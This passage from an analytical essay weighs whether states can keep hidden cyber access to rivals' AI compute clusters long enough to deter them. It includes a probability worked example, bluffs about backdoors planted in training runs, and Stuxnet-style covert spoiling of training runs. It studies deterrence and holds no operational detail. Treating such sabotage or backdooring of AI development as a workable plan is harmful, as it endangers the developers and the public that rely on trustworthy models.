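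Most footholds do badly on the second condition, because the owner can patch, reset or replace the machine. Dependence on foreign parts does better. If a data centre needs components that come mostly from China, the American government can know this for years and still be unable to find another supplier. But such dependence is closer to economic pressure than to hidden access.

A state with footholds at ten companies could reveal one and leave its rival to worry about the rest. But investigators would learn from the revealed foothold what to look for elsewhere, as Google did when it turned copies of the BRICKSTORM malware into search patterns. To protect its other footholds, the state would have to use different tools and entry methods at each company, and its intruders would have to learn and maintain all of them.

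Sometimes the victim reveals the attacker's access. American agencies have publicly warned that Volt Typhoon could disrupt some utilities, so China did not have to point to a single foothold. But China lost the footholds that owners found after the warnings, and it can't say which sites it still holds without losing those too.

A state could also bluff. Delaney suggests that China might claim to have planted backdoors in American training runs, whether or not it had. If American officials couldn't rule this out, they might not trust their own models with sensitive military work. Such a claim takes little effort to make, so it is also easy to dismiss, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. The company would presumably search anyway, which could expose any real backdoor.

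Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vagueness can be useful in deterrence. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. In that example, rivals are unsure when the United States would act, but they don't doubt that its nuclear weapons work. With hidden access, the rival doubts the capability itself, and vagueness does not reduce that doubt.

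Secret sabotage can work without any threat. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models an attack, inspired by Stuxnet, that makes a country misjudge its chance of succeeding at something the attacker wants it to abandon. The attack has to go unobserved. Applied to AI, this might mean slightly spoiling training runs so that the developer blames its own methods. A state with hidden access may prefer this to deterrence because it can start at once without revealing anything. But the state can't use the same operation as a warning, since the developer has to keep blaming itself for the failures.

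### Three claims about access

People who disagree about whether access to AI compute can last for years may be making three different claims. The weakest is that a state will have some access somewhere in a rival's AI industry. A stronger claim is that it will have access to a particular cluster. The strongest is that this access will be reliable enough to base a threat on.

As an invented example, suppose a rival has 20 important clusters, and on any given day an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of being inside each one, independently of the others. Once inside, the intruder has a 50 per cent chance of being able to reach a system that would stop the work, and the attack has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding.

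| Claim | What has to be true on the day | Chance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Some access somewhere | The attacker is inside at least one of the 20 clusters | 99.9% |
| Access to a chosen cluster | The attacker is inside that one | 30% |
| Access that can support a threat | The attacker is inside the chosen cluster, can reach the right system and succeeds | 7.5% |

If the rival can move the project to either of two other clusters, the attacker has to succeed at all three, and the chance of that falls to about 0.04 per cent. The chance would be much higher if one supplier or one management system served all three. But an attacker who depends on a shared weakness can also lose access to all of them at once, as happened to the intruders who used SolarWinds' updates.

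The evidence for the first claim is good. State hackers have broken into security companies, phone companies and, if the Harrises' informants are right, at least one leading AI company's data centre, and they keep coming back. This is mostly what Hendrycks and Khoja establish when they describe how exposed AI companies are.

The second claim is plausible for a limited time, but becomes less plausible for dates further ahead. A single foothold seldom lasts five years, and the cluster that matters by then may not exist yet. An attacker who keeps breaking in has a fair chance of being in a chosen cluster on a given day, while one who plants access and leaves it alone has a poor chance.

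Wildeford and Delaney doubt the third claim, and no public case supports it. Nobody is known to have held access for years as a threat and then successfully carried out the threat. Secret operations could have come closer, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

The more a rival stands to gain from its AI project, the more reliable the access must be to deter it. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might give up the project if they thought sabotage was likely enough to make it fail, even when the possible gains seemed to justify the risk. A 7.5 per cent chance of sabotage is unlikely to stop a government that expects lasting dominance, especially if the damage is a delay of some months. An attacker that thinks its attack will probably fail and reveal everything may also decide against trying, and a rival that understands this has little to fear.

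Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow American AI by at least six months. This is the product of a 70 per cent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China then causes such a delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The commenter who expects hacking to fade after a few years gives about 60 per cent for the milder forms of sabotage. Both numbers are personal judgements. Delaney's estimate also covers missiles and hired criminals, so the chance that hidden access alone would be enough to cause the delay must be lower.
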